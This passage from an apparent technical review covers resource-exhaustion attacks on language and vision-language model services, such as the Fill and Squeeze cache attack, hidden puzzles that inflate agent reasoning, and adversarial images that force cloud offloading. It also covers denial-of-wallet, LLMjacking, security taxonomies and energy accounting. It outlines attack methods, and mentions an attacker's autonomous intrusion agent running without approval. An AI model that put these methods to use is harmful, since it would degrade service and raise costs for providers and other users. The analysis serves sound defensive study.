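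When the cache is nearly full, a small request can make the server evict a much larger one. Wang and colleagues used this in an attack they call Fill and Squeeze. The attacker, who needs only an ordinary customer's access, fills the cache with requests that produce long answers, then adds just enough work to keep it full, so that the server repeatedly evicts and recomputes requests.

### What Fill and Squeeze did to other users

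The main experiments used vLLM 0.11.2 with its default scheduling, one GPU and no memory quotas for individual customers. All the models received only text, including Gemma3-12B, which can also read images. The table gives the average time to first token for ordinary users, in seconds. Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack are earlier attacks that make models produce longer outputs, and they send requests on a fixed schedule.

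| Model | No attack | Engorgio | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, ordinary text prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

Text prompts that asked for long answers raised the wait about 75-fold for Qwen3-8B and 740-fold for Gemma3-12B. The prompts were written in normal language, so the attacker didn't need to know anything about the models' weights.

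Waits were distributed differently across users for the two models. For Qwen3-8B, one user in a hundred waited at least 400 seconds. These users account for at least 4 of the 11 seconds in the average, so many others waited much less. For Gemma3-12B, the 99th percentile was 168 seconds, less than twice the average, so long waits were common. Gemma's weights take about 24 GB, which leaves less room for the cache on the same GPU and may partly explain why it did worse.

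Answers also arrived more slowly once they had begun. For Qwen3-8B, the time per output token rose 5.6-fold, from 35 to 194 milliseconds. A full cache alone could not cause such a large increase, so evictions and recomputation must account for much of the delay.

The number of evictions is a poor measure of the harm. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the complete attack caused fewer evictions than filling the cache without the second stage (268 versus 854), but a longer average wait (12.1 seconds versus 3.6 seconds).

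In Wang and colleagues' table, attacks on output length harmed other users when the long answers filled the server's memory, but not otherwise. This supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, which is that such attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers. LoopLLM barely affected other users in the first experiment, but in this one it made them wait twelve times as long, and the server evicted requests 1,104 times. On the distilled DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack by itself caused a longer wait than Fill and Squeeze with ordinary prompts. Engorgio caused no evictions and hardly changed the wait on any of the three models.

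Results from SGLang, another widely used serving engine, support this reading. With Gemma3-12B, the average wait was 201 seconds under Engorgio, 267 under LoopLLM and 212 under Fill and Squeeze. Engorgio had no measurable effect on the same model in vLLM. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that SGLang reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens for every request it admits, even if the answer turns out to be shorter. At that rate, 45 requests would use up a budget of 184,000 tokens while much of the physical memory was still empty.

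### More memory, shorter answers and other schedules

Wang and colleagues also kept the attack's strength constant and divided the model among two, four or eight GPUs. Four GPUs reduced the waits considerably compared with two, and with eight the attack no longer worked. The extra GPUs help more than their number suggests, because the server stores the weights only once:

| GPUs of 48 GB | Memory available to the server | Left for the cache | Tokens of cache for Qwen3-8B |
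|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 GB | 27 GB | 184,000 |
| 2 | 86 GB | 70 GB | 480,000 |
| 4 | 173 GB | 157 GB | 1.1 million |
| 8 | 346 GB | 330 GB | 2.2 million |

Eight GPUs provide about twelve times the cache of one, according to calculations from the earlier figures that leave out temporary buffers. An attacker could respond by sending more requests, though the experiment didn't test this. In a busy service, ordinary customers would also fill part of the extra space. In a simulation based on 10.3 million real requests, the attack cost about 40 per cent less at busy times because ordinary traffic had already used some of the memory.

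The type of traffic also mattered. The main results come from short instructions. When ordinary users held longer conversations instead, the average wait under attack was 2.6 seconds for Qwen3-8B and 66 seconds for Gemma3-12B, but output tokens arrived more slowly, at 254 instead of 194 milliseconds each for Qwen3-8B.

The attack failed against Llama-3.1-8B. Users waited 0.13 seconds under attack and 0.14 without it, although the time per output token rose from 32 to 54 milliseconds. The researchers attribute the failure to a limit of 8,192 tokens on the combined length of prompt and answer, and to the model's tendency to end its answers early. They doubt that providers will accept such tight limits, since customers want models that can read whole code repositories.

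A different admission rule could remove most of the blocking. If the server skipped a request that didn't fit and admitted a smaller one behind it, short questions would no longer wait for a large request. Fair queuing, which shares capacity among customers, would have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues argue for both but did not measure either, and they note that an attacker could send small requests to take the places that open up. Neither rule would free the memory that running requests already use, so answers would still arrive slowly.

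All the attack experiments ran on a single server, and none targeted a production service. The effects could be much smaller for a provider with many servers, customer quotas or a different scheduler.

### Images and videos in the same queue as text

An attacker using text prompts has to fill most of the cache during decoding, one token at a time for each answer. An image fills its share during prefill, before the model generates any of its answer. But the server soon recovers this memory if the answer is short.

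Ordinary images and videos already delay other users. Papaioannou and Doudali (2026) measured this delay in *Rocks, Pebbles and Sand*, using a server with four Nvidia H100 GPUs and models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Gemma and Qwen families. They first ran each request alone.

| Request | Tokens in the cache | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 10 to 10,000 | mostly 0.01 to 0.1 s |
| Image | 1,000 to 10,000 | usually under 1 s |
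| Video | 10,000 to 100,000 or more | mostly 1 to 10 s |

They then used a mix of 70 per cent text, 20 per cent image and 10 per cent video requests. Under vLLM's first-come order, text requests waited behind videos. The server already split long prefills into smaller pieces, which lets other requests continue in between, but this didn't prevent the delays.

An alternative scheduler, RPS-Serve, estimates each request's prefill time and memory and puts light requests first. A request's priority rises as it waits, so heavy requests are eventually processed too. With the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA model, image requests started 3 to 10 seconds sooner than under vLLM's usual order, while videos started 1.5 to 3 seconds later. Text requests still waited an average of 1.96 seconds, whereas 99 per cent started within 0.53 seconds when only text was running.

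These tests suggest how such a scheduler would respond to an attacker, although none of them involved one. Someone who sent many long videos would mostly delay other users' videos. An altered picture that made the model write thousands of tokens would be harder to handle. RPS-Serve estimates only the work before the first output token, so it would schedule the request like any other picture, without accounting for the long answer.

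Running the vision encoder on separate GPUs is a less dependable remedy. When Papaioannou and Doudali gave two GPUs to the encoder and two to the language model, 60 to 80 per cent of the total GPU capacity stood idle. Compared with ordinary vLLM, InternVL, which has a slow encoder, responded up to 35 per cent faster, but the large LLaVA model, which spends little time on encoding, became up to 50 per cent slower. A provider with hundreds of GPUs can divide them between the encoder and the language model in closer proportion to demand.

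A few unusual requests may be enough to cause such delays. Moghadampanah and colleagues examined production-like requests from *ServeGen* (2025), a study of real workloads that includes a tool for imitating them. Many requests contained only one or two images, and requests with many images were rare. A provider that planned for the average number of images would be poorly prepared for a customer who deliberately sent requests with many images.

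### Altered pictures that move work to the cloud

Some systems run a small model on the user's device and send only difficult inputs to a larger model in the cloud. An attacker can overload the cloud by making easy pictures look difficult, without lengthening any answer. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GateDrain* with two image classifiers. The small model took 1.3 milliseconds per picture and the large one 27.4. The device sent each picture to the cloud unless the probability of the small model's first choice exceeded that of its second by at least 0.72.

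Without an attack, 46.3 per cent of pictures went to the cloud. After faint alterations calculated from the small model's weights, 99.9 per cent did, which is 2.16 times as many. When the researchers calculated the alterations on a different model, the share was 69.4 per cent. When they reused a single alteration for all pictures, it was 78.8 per cent. An attacker who can choose the pictures doesn't need to alter them, since nearly half of the ordinary ones already go to the cloud.

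The researchers then simulated the cloud queue, using the processing times they had measured. Fifty requests arrived every second, and the cloud could process about 36.5. They varied the attacker's share of the requests but kept the total constant.

| Share of requests from the attacker | Cloud load | 99th-percentile response time for ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | about 165 ms |
| 40% | 93% | 834 ms |
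| 50% | 100% | 1,738 ms |
| 60 or 80% | over 100% | about 1,755 ms |

A little more than doubling the cloud work per hostile request made the slowest responses take about ten times as long, because the service reached its limit. The response time stops rising at about 1.75 seconds because the simulated system holds at most 64 requests, and 64 × 27.4 milliseconds is 1.75 seconds. When the system is full, the cloud refuses requests instead of making them wait longer. A system with room for 128 requests would have shown waits about twice as long under the same overload, so the tenfold increase depends as much on the queue's size as on the attack.

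How much the attack slows ordinary users also depends on when requests arrive. When all the devices sent their requests at the same moment each second, ordinary users' 99th-percentile latency was already 757 milliseconds without an attack, and the attack raised it only 2.3-fold. With regular but unsynchronised requests, the attack raised it 12.8-fold.

When the cloud refused a request, the user got the small model's less accurate answer instead. This kind of overload can therefore reduce accuracy without stopping the service. In the simulation, quotas and priority for logged-in customers protected those customers well, but the strictest version refused 52 per cent of the legitimate cloud requests from anonymous users.

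A phone that sends hard pictures to a large VLM could have the same weakness. The exact figures wouldn't apply, because a VLM's answers vary in length and its server processes many requests together, whereas the simulated cloud handled one picture at a time. The simulation also left out network delays.

### How much capacity providers have to spare

Providers rarely publish the load on their servers, but several have been short of capacity in 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) said that its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion. It acknowledged that this growth had strained its infrastructure and that reliability and performance had suffered for its free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. The statement accompanied an agreement with Amazon for more computing capacity, up to 5 gigawatts according to GeekWire. GeekWire also reported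 that OpenAI, a competitor, had claimed a week earlier that Anthropic had failed to buy enough capacity.

The Information reported the same year that Claude's uptime had slipped because server capacity lagged behind demand. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) described tighter usage limits and periodic outages. In October, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft has been short of chips too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*, reported in July that Microsoft was supplying its own Copilot products before its Azure cloud customers.

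Spare capacity is expensive, so companies limit how much they keep. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much their customers will need. Buying too much reduces their profits, but they lose customers to competitors if they don't buy enough.

Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, published survey figures in November 2026. In the previous 30 days, rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked work at 62 per cent of the companies using Claude, 37 per cent of those using ChatGPT and 32 per cent of those using Gemini. The figures also count limits that were part of the plan a customer bought, so they overstate how often the servers were full.

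The companies and reporters blame these problems on growing demand, not attackers. A shortage means that a provider has few idle machines to switch on when the average request suddenly takes more work, but it doesn't prove that the provider's servers are running close to 100 per cent load. Usage limits exist partly to prevent that, and they restrict attackers as well as customers.

A large provider's size protects it better than its spare capacity does. If a service handles 10,000 requests a second at 90 per cent load, an attacker would need to add about 110 requests every second, each taking ten times the usual work, to reach full load. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-8B on a single GPU, 180 requests were enough for a whole run. A company that runs an open model on one or two of its own machines is therefore much easier to overload than a provider that can spread the same requests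 over thousands.

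## What attackers gain and who pays

An attacker may send compute-heavy requests to take a service offline, extort money from its operator, hurt a competitor, run up somebody's bill or delay a machine that needs a quick answer. Overloading a large provider can take over a hundred extra requests of this kind every second, while one late answer may be enough to make a robot fail. Whether the attacker pays for the requests depends on how the service charges and whose account it charges.

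### What longer answers add to a bill

Suppose a provider charges 10 dollars per million output tokens, a round figure chosen for illustration. The charge for the answers is

number of answers × average tokens per answer × price per token.

If answers average 150 tokens, 100,000 of them contain 15 million tokens and cost 150 dollars. If altered pictures or puzzles raise the average to 4,000 tokens, the total rises to 400 million tokens and 4,000 dollars. That is an extra 3,850 dollars for the same number of requests.

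The total bill rises by a smaller factor than the output does, because it also includes a charge for input that stays the same. If each request includes a picture of 2,000 visual tokens, at 2 dollars per million input tokens, the pictures add 400 dollars in both cases. The total then rises eightfold, from 550 to 4,400 dollars, while output rises nearly 27-fold.

Longer answers also let an attacker cause a given loss with fewer requests. At this price, 10 billion output tokens cost 100,000 dollars. To cause that loss in one day, an attacker would need about 770 ordinary answers per second, or 29 per second if each answer were 4,000 tokens long.

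### Who pays under each kind of pricing

| How the attacker reaches the model | Who pays for the extra tokens |
|---|---|
| Own account, charged per token | The attacker |
| Own account, flat monthly fee | The provider, up to the plan's usage limit |
| Free tier | The provider |
| App built on another firm's model | The app owner |
| Open model on a company's own machines | That company, in electricity, rented hardware or lost capacity |
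| Picture, document or tool that someone else's agent uses | Whoever pays for the agent |
| Stolen credentials | The account holder |

When an attacker pays per token, the 4,000 dollars in the example go to the provider as revenue, and the provider loses money only if the price doesn't cover the cost of the work. That can happen with very long answers, or with enormous pictures that the server decompresses and then shrinks, because the work per token rises while the price per token stays the same.

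Paying for tokens deters an attacker who wants to cause a financial loss, but not necessarily one who wants an outage. In the experiment that slowed a single-GPU server with 180 requests, answers of 4,000 tokens each would have cost the attacker about 7 dollars in total at the illustrative price. Such an attack harms other customers, and the provider may have to refund them or lose their business.

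On a free tier, the provider pays for every token, so the attacker's main expense is creating accounts. If each account allowed 50 answers a day, an attacker would need 2,000 accounts to get 100,000 answers in one day. The provider would probably lose less than the answers' list price of 4,000 dollars, since that price normally includes a profit.

A business that builds an app on another firm's model is in a worse position. For instance, a shop's chatbot might let any visitor upload a photograph of a damaged product. The visitor pays nothing, but the shop pays the model provider for each token, so the provider earns more when the answers are longer. A paid app can lose money the same way. If a customer pays 20 dollars a month, 2 million output tokens use up that sum. That is over 13,000 ordinary answers, but only 500 answers of 4,000 tokens, or about 17 a day.

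When an attacker hides a puzzle in a web page, the person whose agent reads the page pays for the extra reasoning. In Kumar and colleagues' example about the first human on Mars, the puzzle would raise the price of the reasoning from about 0.4 to 10.6 cents. Few users would notice that increase on one question, but a company whose agents read thousands of such pages would. The attacker pays nothing more for each additional reader.

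### Attacks on the victim's budget

A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the victim's computing bill rather than causing an outage. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, describes it in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* as a high volume of operations aimed at a service that charges by use. The attacker doesn't strictly need a high volume, as the billing example shows. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems. Its *Cost Harvesting* entry covers both many simple queries and a few complex ones, and mentions vision-language pipelines among the services at risk.

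The attacker needs a way to send requests at someone else's expense and enough time before the victim notices. Automatic scaling, in which a cloud service adds machines as load rises, protects users from an outage but can increase the loss, because the operator pays for the added machines. If an attack caused a company to rent 50 extra GPUs at 3 dollars an hour each for a 48-hour weekend, it would cost the company 7,200 dollars, even if every user got an answer on time.

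There is some evidence that criminals generate AI activity to increase a victim's bill. Business Standard (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw growing use of this technique, called Cost Harvesting, between July 2025 and June 2026. CrowdStrike also found that "AI Model Access" techniques made up 16 per cent of the ATLAS techniques it observed. That category covers more than attacks on budgets, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many companies had their bills deliberately inflated.

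A few months earlier, MITRE still rated the technique only "feasible" and listed no case studies, according to PromptRiskDB's *Cost Harvesting*, a third-party copy of MITRE's data from May 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. CrowdStrike's observations would justify a "realized" rating if MITRE accepts them. The "feasible" rating is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because MITRE's whole database held only 33 case studies in September 2025.

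All the cost-raising images described so far come from researchers' experiments, and no attacker is confirmed to have used one in the real incidents below. An attacker who has found a free chatbot or a stolen key can ask for long answers, which takes less skill than altering a picture. Altered pictures would be more useful against an app that accepts photographs but gives the user little control over the question.

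### Stolen access to models

Criminals can also cause large bills without wanting to harm the victim. In LLMjacking, they steal access to a company's language models to use them for free or sell the access to others. MITRE classifies this as resource hijacking, separate from Cost Harvesting, in which the attacker's goal is financial harm.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on incidents that Google's Mandiant business investigated. According to its main findings on cost, quoted in Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), fraudulent charges exceeded 100,000 dollars in a single day in individual incidents, and the total reached 1 million dollars at some organisations before they cut off the access. Cryptojacking, the theft of computing power to produce cryptocurrency, usually runs up costs more gradually.

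The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that some had never switched on the model services they were charged for. The attackers got into their cloud accounts and activated the services themselves. One source of valid credentials was public code on GitHub, where developers sometimes publish keys by mistake. A company can therefore receive a large bill for AI even if it doesn't offer an AI product.

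Sugue describes a service that sold unlimited model access for about 60 dollars a month and left one victim with almost 1 million dollars in model costs. The service would have needed roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions to match that sum, but it could profit from far fewer because it didn't pay for the tokens. Google calls the gateways that combine and resell stolen access "LLM Mixers". Muncaster reports that some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in selling the access, and that Google expects LLMjacking to take priority over cryptojacking.

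In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second. The loss depends on the length of the answers as well as the number of calls. At the illustrative price, 500,000 answers would cost 750 dollars at 150 tokens each and 20,000 dollars at 4,000 tokens each, before any charge for input. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted temporary service accounts while checking the victim's billing page to see the cost. Someone who wanted to inflate the bill might do the same, so investigators can't always infer the motive from the activity.

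Thieves also look for models that companies run on their own machines. The security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers sent it the full instructions for an agent meant to break into other systems, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

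The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were reconnaissance, attempts with stolen keys or searches for exposed configuration files, so the figure measures interest in unprotected models rather than the number of hijacked ones. The owner of a hijacked model on private hardware may never get an invoice for the stolen tokens, but loses GPU capacity and gets slower answers. On a small server, that could amount to a denial of service, even though the thief would prefer the model to keep working.

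### Outages, extortion and harm to competitors

To cause an outage, an attacker must use up a service's spare capacity or find a software flaw that crashes it. Altered pictures did not cause the documented outages and disruptions at AI companies. In November 2023, OpenAI blamed periodic ChatGPT outages on abnormal traffic that resembled a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a service at once. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks, but gave few details of the method.

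OWASP's 2025 entry cites a 2023 attack on Sourcegraph, which makes tools for searching and writing code. One of the company's engineers had accidentally published an administrator's access token. An outsider used it to get into the administration system, raise the usage limits on other people's accounts and give them free access to the language model behind Sourcegraph's product. The company noticed a sharp rise in use. OWASP lists this as a denial-of-service attack, but it was caused by a leaked credential and has more in common with the resale of access that Google found three years later.

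None of the three companies reported a ransom demand. An extortionist would have to show that the attack works and could be repeated, and a short interruption is enough to show this. Unlike a network flood, sending computation-heavy requests requires an account on most model services, which the provider can close and perhaps trace through the payment. Someone who already controls thousands of hijacked computers has little reason to learn how to alter pictures to overload a model.

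A competitor could gain from an outage if the victim's customers left, or from a large bill if the victim had little money. A large bill is easier to cause when the target is a small company that lets the public use its app. Suppose the company budgets 4,000 dollars a month for output tokens and its app stops when the money runs out. Ordinary visitors could get about 2.7 million answers of 150 tokens each before that happened, but an attacker could exhaust the budget with 100,000 long answers. The spending limit would then cap the company's bill but take the app offline.

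There is less evidence for this motive than for theft. The reports on LLMjacking describe criminals who want to make money from the access, and none of OpenAI, DeepSeek and Sourcegraph identified a competitor as the attacker. CrowdStrike found that some attackers aim to cause financial damage, but they could as easily be vandals or former employees with a grudge as competitors. A competitor would have good reason to hide its identity, so the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence against this motive.

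### Systems that need an answer in time

For an attacker who wants to delay a vehicle or robot, one late answer at a bad moment may be enough. The attacker doesn't have to exhaust a shared server or cause a large bill. Gu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that recognises a pedestrian a second late. Whether this leads to an accident depends on how far ahead the vehicle plans and what it does while it waits.

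If a model normally answers in t seconds and the system can wait at most D seconds, an attack causes a missed deadline when its amplification factor for response time exceeds

D ÷ t.

If a robot can wait one second for a model that normally responds in 0.4 seconds, an attack must slow the model more than 2.5-fold to make it late. The printed office sign in Han and colleagues' experiment lengthened response times 4.74-fold for Kimi-VL and about twofold for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. At a normal response time of 0.4 seconds for all three models, the sign would make only Kimi-VL miss the one-second deadline, but all three would miss a deadline of 0.6 seconds. A slowdown that would hardly matter for a chatbot can therefore disable a robot with a tight deadline.

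Averages can hide this risk. If an attack delays only one answer in a hundred beyond the deadline, the average response time may barely change, but a robot that queries its model every second would still miss 36 deadlines an hour. Gu and colleagues note that designers of such systems often compare the deadline with the worst-case execution time, the longest a computation can take.

The attacker needs to put something in front of a camera or into the data the system reads, but doesn't need an account and pays for no tokens. The evidence comes from experiments, such as Han and colleagues' sign and the simulated car in the VidDoS study, not from accidents on public roads. In a real vehicle, other software might brake or slow down without waiting for the language model. A robot that stops safely may only lose working time, while one that keeps moving on old information could hit something.

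An attack can also drain a device's battery, even if every answer arrives on time. Gu and colleagues describe a sensor that runs out of power before finishing its task because its model uses ten times the planned energy. If the model accounted for all the sensor's consumption, a battery meant to last 100 days would last 10.

The attacker's gain from slowing a content filter depends on what happens to unchecked material, as it does with the agents' safety filters described earlier. A delay could get forbidden material through if the platform publishes posts when a check takes too long, or block other people's posts if the platform holds them back. The evidence for such delays is in *From Shield to Target*, which used text in test systems rather than altered pictures.

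### How OWASP, NIST and MITRE classify the attacks

Security organisations have only recently begun to treat the cost of a request as a separate problem. In the latest edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, published on 3 August 2026, "unbounded consumption", the category for excessive use of a model, rose from tenth place to sixth (OWASP, 2026). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by the security vendor Invicti that quotes the list, OWASP shifted the emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry. Attackers can cause "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost to themselves", for example with requests that combine images and text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* attributes the rise to the resources and money needed to deal with the problem.

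Earlier editions relied on experts' votes. For the new one, OWASP also tested the experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents. Invicti reports that the vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. Project founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, another security company, that the team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639, or 86 per cent, had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort.

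The rank therefore mostly reflects expert opinion, not how often attacks occur. Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text changes a model's behaviour, came first although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Vulnerability databases also record software flaws much more reliably than unexpected bills, so a memory flaw in vLLM gets an entry, but a shop's 4,000-dollar bill for a month of strange chatbot traffic probably doesn't. Unbounded consumption also includes stolen credentials and attempts to copy a model through its answers, so its move to sixth place is weak evidence about altered pictures in particular.

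NIST (2025) classifies attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to damage. It puts energy-latency attacks under "availability breakdown", meaning deliberate interference with other users' timely access to a system. NIST lists these attacks by name under predictive AI, such as image classifiers. For generative AI, which includes VLMs, it lists "increased computation" among the attacks on availability. NIST describes energy-latency attacks as needing only black-box access. This description fits puzzles sent as text better than most published image attacks, which need the model's weights.

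A pure denial-of-wallet attack fits this scheme badly, because other users may get their answers on time while the owner's bill grows. MITRE classifies it under *Cost Harvesting*, which is separate from *Denial of AI Service*. Denial of AI Service covers floods and inputs that demand a lot of useless computation, when the aim is to degrade or shut down a service. Cost Harvesting covers similar inputs when the aim is a higher bill. Its subdivision *Resource-Intensive Queries* includes sponge examples for vision and language models, and MITRE notes that a few computation-heavy queries may be harder to detect than a flood.

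The table applies the three schemes to some of the cases above. NIST leaves attacks on the platform around a model, which would include most credential theft, to traditional cybersecurity classifications.

| Case | OWASP | NIST | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures that overload a shared server | Unbounded consumption | Availability breakdown | Denial of AI Service |
| The same pictures sent to raise an app owner's bill | Unbounded consumption | No clear category | Cost Harvesting |
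| Stolen access for resale | Unbounded consumption | Traditional cybersecurity | Resource hijacking |

As of May 2026, MITRE graded Denial of AI Service as "demonstrated", one step above Cost Harvesting, according to PromptRiskDB. The supporting case was an exercise in which researchers attacked desktop applications for language models. MITRE's categories depend on the sender's intent, which a victim often can't establish from its logs. A company that finds 100,000 unexplained long answers on its account can see what they cost, but may not be able to tell whether the sender wanted to hurt it, sell the answers or use them.

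## How providers can measure the cost of inference

Customers pay by the token, so token counts are the most familiar measure of a request's cost. But they are a poor guide to how much a request burdens other users, because two requests with the same number of tokens can hold accelerator memory for very different lengths of time. A provider needs several measurements to detect an attack or judge how serious it is.

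### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input text tokens | Prefill work, initial cache | Savings when the server reuses an earlier prefill |
| Visual tokens | Prefill work and cache for images | Downloading, decompression and the vision encoder |
| Reasoning and output tokens | Number of decoding steps | The higher cost of later tokens, the effect of batch size |
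| Accelerator time | Encoding, prefill and decoding | CPU work, memory held, differences in power |
| Cache memory × time | Space that other requests can't use | The computation in encoding and prefill |
| Energy | Electricity used | Memory held, delay to waiting requests |

Counting only the tokens in the visible answer would miss most of the computation caused by a puzzle hidden in the request. The number of visual tokens is also a poor measure of how much computation the image encoder does. When Moghadampanah and colleagues compared image and text requests, LLaVA-OneVision had the smallest relative increase in energy use, even though it uses many visual tokens.

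The energy used to generate an output token varies with batch size and the type of task. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on one B200 GPU and found that each token of ordinary conversation used 0.151 joules with up to 512 requests in a batch and 0.209 joules with up to 128. With up to 128 requests, each token of step-by-step problem-solving used 0.312 joules, because the GPU had to read more cache for each request.

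Accelerator time has a similar weakness, because a chip's power draw varies with its workload. *TokenJoule* (2026), an energy model for language models, starts from the observation that no single average power figure converts running time into energy. In Moghadampanah and colleagues' tests with batches of 32, an A100 GPU drew about 400 watts on text but typically between 100 and 250 while it encoded images, so a second of GPU time could use anywhere from about 100 to 400 joules.

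Memory multiplied by time comes closest to measuring what a request takes from others on a server with a full cache. If the brief prefill is left out, it is roughly

cache per token × (input tokens + ½ × output tokens) × output tokens × time per output token.

The factor of one half is included because the answer's share of the cache grows from zero to its full size. The table shows this calculation for two requests to Qwen3 8B, using the 35 milliseconds per output token that ordinary users saw on the 48 GB GPU before the Fill and Squeeze attack.

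| | Large picture, short answer | Short question, long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 4,000 | 200 |
| Output tokens | 200 | 4,000 |
| Total tokens | 4,200 | 4,200 |
| Cache at the end | 0.62 GB | 0.62 GB |
| Average cache during decoding | 0.60 GB | 0.32 GB |
| Decoding time | 7 s | 140 s |
| Memory × time | 4.2 GB-seconds | 45 GB-seconds |

The two requests have the same totals and peak memory, but the second uses almost eleven times as much memory over time. The price reflects only part of this difference. At the illustrative rates of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the second request costs about 4 cents, compared with 1 cent for the first.

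A request's gigabyte-seconds also depend on how many other requests the server is handling. During the attack, the time per output token rose to 194 milliseconds. At that speed, the second request would take about 250 GB-seconds to produce the same output, so an innocent customer could look like an attacker. A provider can avoid this by counting decoding steps instead of seconds. The two requests then come to 0.8 million and 8.8 million token-steps, however busy the server is.

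### Reading energy from the accelerator

Nvidia's GPUs report their power draw through a software interface, the Nvidia Management Library. A monitoring program reads the power at regular intervals, multiplies each reading by the length of the interval and adds up the results. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JouleShare*, took a reading every 100 milliseconds and subtracted the power that the GPU drew when idle:

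energy = Σ max(power − idle power, 0) × interval.

Subtracting idle power isolates the energy that the requests added, which is the right quantity for judging an attack. An estimate of the electricity bill has to include idle power.

Power readings must be frequent enough to capture the stage being measured. In tests by Moghadampanah and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5's encoder took only about 12 milliseconds per image. They measured power every 5 milliseconds, which gives two or three readings during encoding. A monitor that took a reading every 100 milliseconds would usually miss encoding altogether.

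GPU readings also omit the power used by the rest of the server and the data centre. Luo and colleagues estimate that GPUs use 60 to 75 per cent of a single server's power, and Chung and colleagues estimate that accelerators use 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's. On the second estimate, total energy is 1.4 to 2 times the accelerator reading. The omission matters most for attacks on image preparation, because a GPU may draw little more than its idle power while it waits for a CPU to decompress a very large image, so its reading would hardly change.

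The energy a GPU uses while idle is harder to assign to requests. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that a GPU with a program loaded keeps drawing elevated power while the program is idle. In recordings of serving workloads, these idle periods accounted for up to 65 per cent of all energy used. No particular request causes this use. If a provider divides it among the requests that arrive, each request appears to use more energy at night than at noon, and an alarm set on energy per request could go off because traffic is low.

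### Dividing a batch's energy among its requests

A GPU gives one power reading for everything it is doing, so when it decodes 32 requests together, the provider knows the total but needs a rule to divide it among them. Luo and colleagues found that serving eight text requests in one fixed batch used 1,989 joules on average, compared with 8,532 for serving them one after another. There is no obvious way to divide that saving among the eight requests.

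The simplest rule divides a batch's energy among its requests in proportion to their tokens. Luo and colleagues compared this rule with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among those who contribute to it. Each request's share is the average energy it adds when it joins the batch, taken over every order in which the requests could have joined.

Suppose the picture request from the earlier example would use 100 joules alone, the long answer would use 600, and the two together would use 640. The picture request adds 100 joules if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 70 joules. The long answer adds 600 or 540, so its share is 570. The token rule would assign 320 joules to each because their token totals are equal.

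The real errors went in the same direction. In the worst case, the token rule assigned 2,528 joules to a request whose Shapley value was 975 joules. That request had a prompt of 8,254 tokens and shared a batch with requests that had short prompts and long answers. On average, the rule assigned roughly a quarter of a batch's energy to the wrong requests, under both static and continuous batching. The experiments used only text, but visual tokens are also input tokens, so a provider that ranked its customers by this rule would probably overestimate the energy used by people who send large pictures and underestimate the energy used by an attacker who obtains long answers.

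Exact Shapley values are impractical in a live service, since a group of eight requests needs 255 separate runs. The JouleShare team therefore trained a small linear model to predict each request's share of the energy from separate counts of its input and output tokens. By the same measure, the model assigned about 6 per cent of the energy to the wrong requests under static batching and 9 per cent under continuous batching, and each prediction takes 0.003 milliseconds. Even with separate counts, the model was not much more accurate than the token rule when the team chose its weights to fit only the total energy of whole batches.

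In a live service, the provider would measure energy use over short windows and divide each window's total among the requests active in it. This method still needs testing on real traffic, and the largest model in the experiments had 14 billion parameters. Any rule that divides energy among active requests also misses the harm to users whose requests are waiting for space in a full batch. Those requests use almost no energy, but their users are the ones an attack harms.

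### Published energy figures

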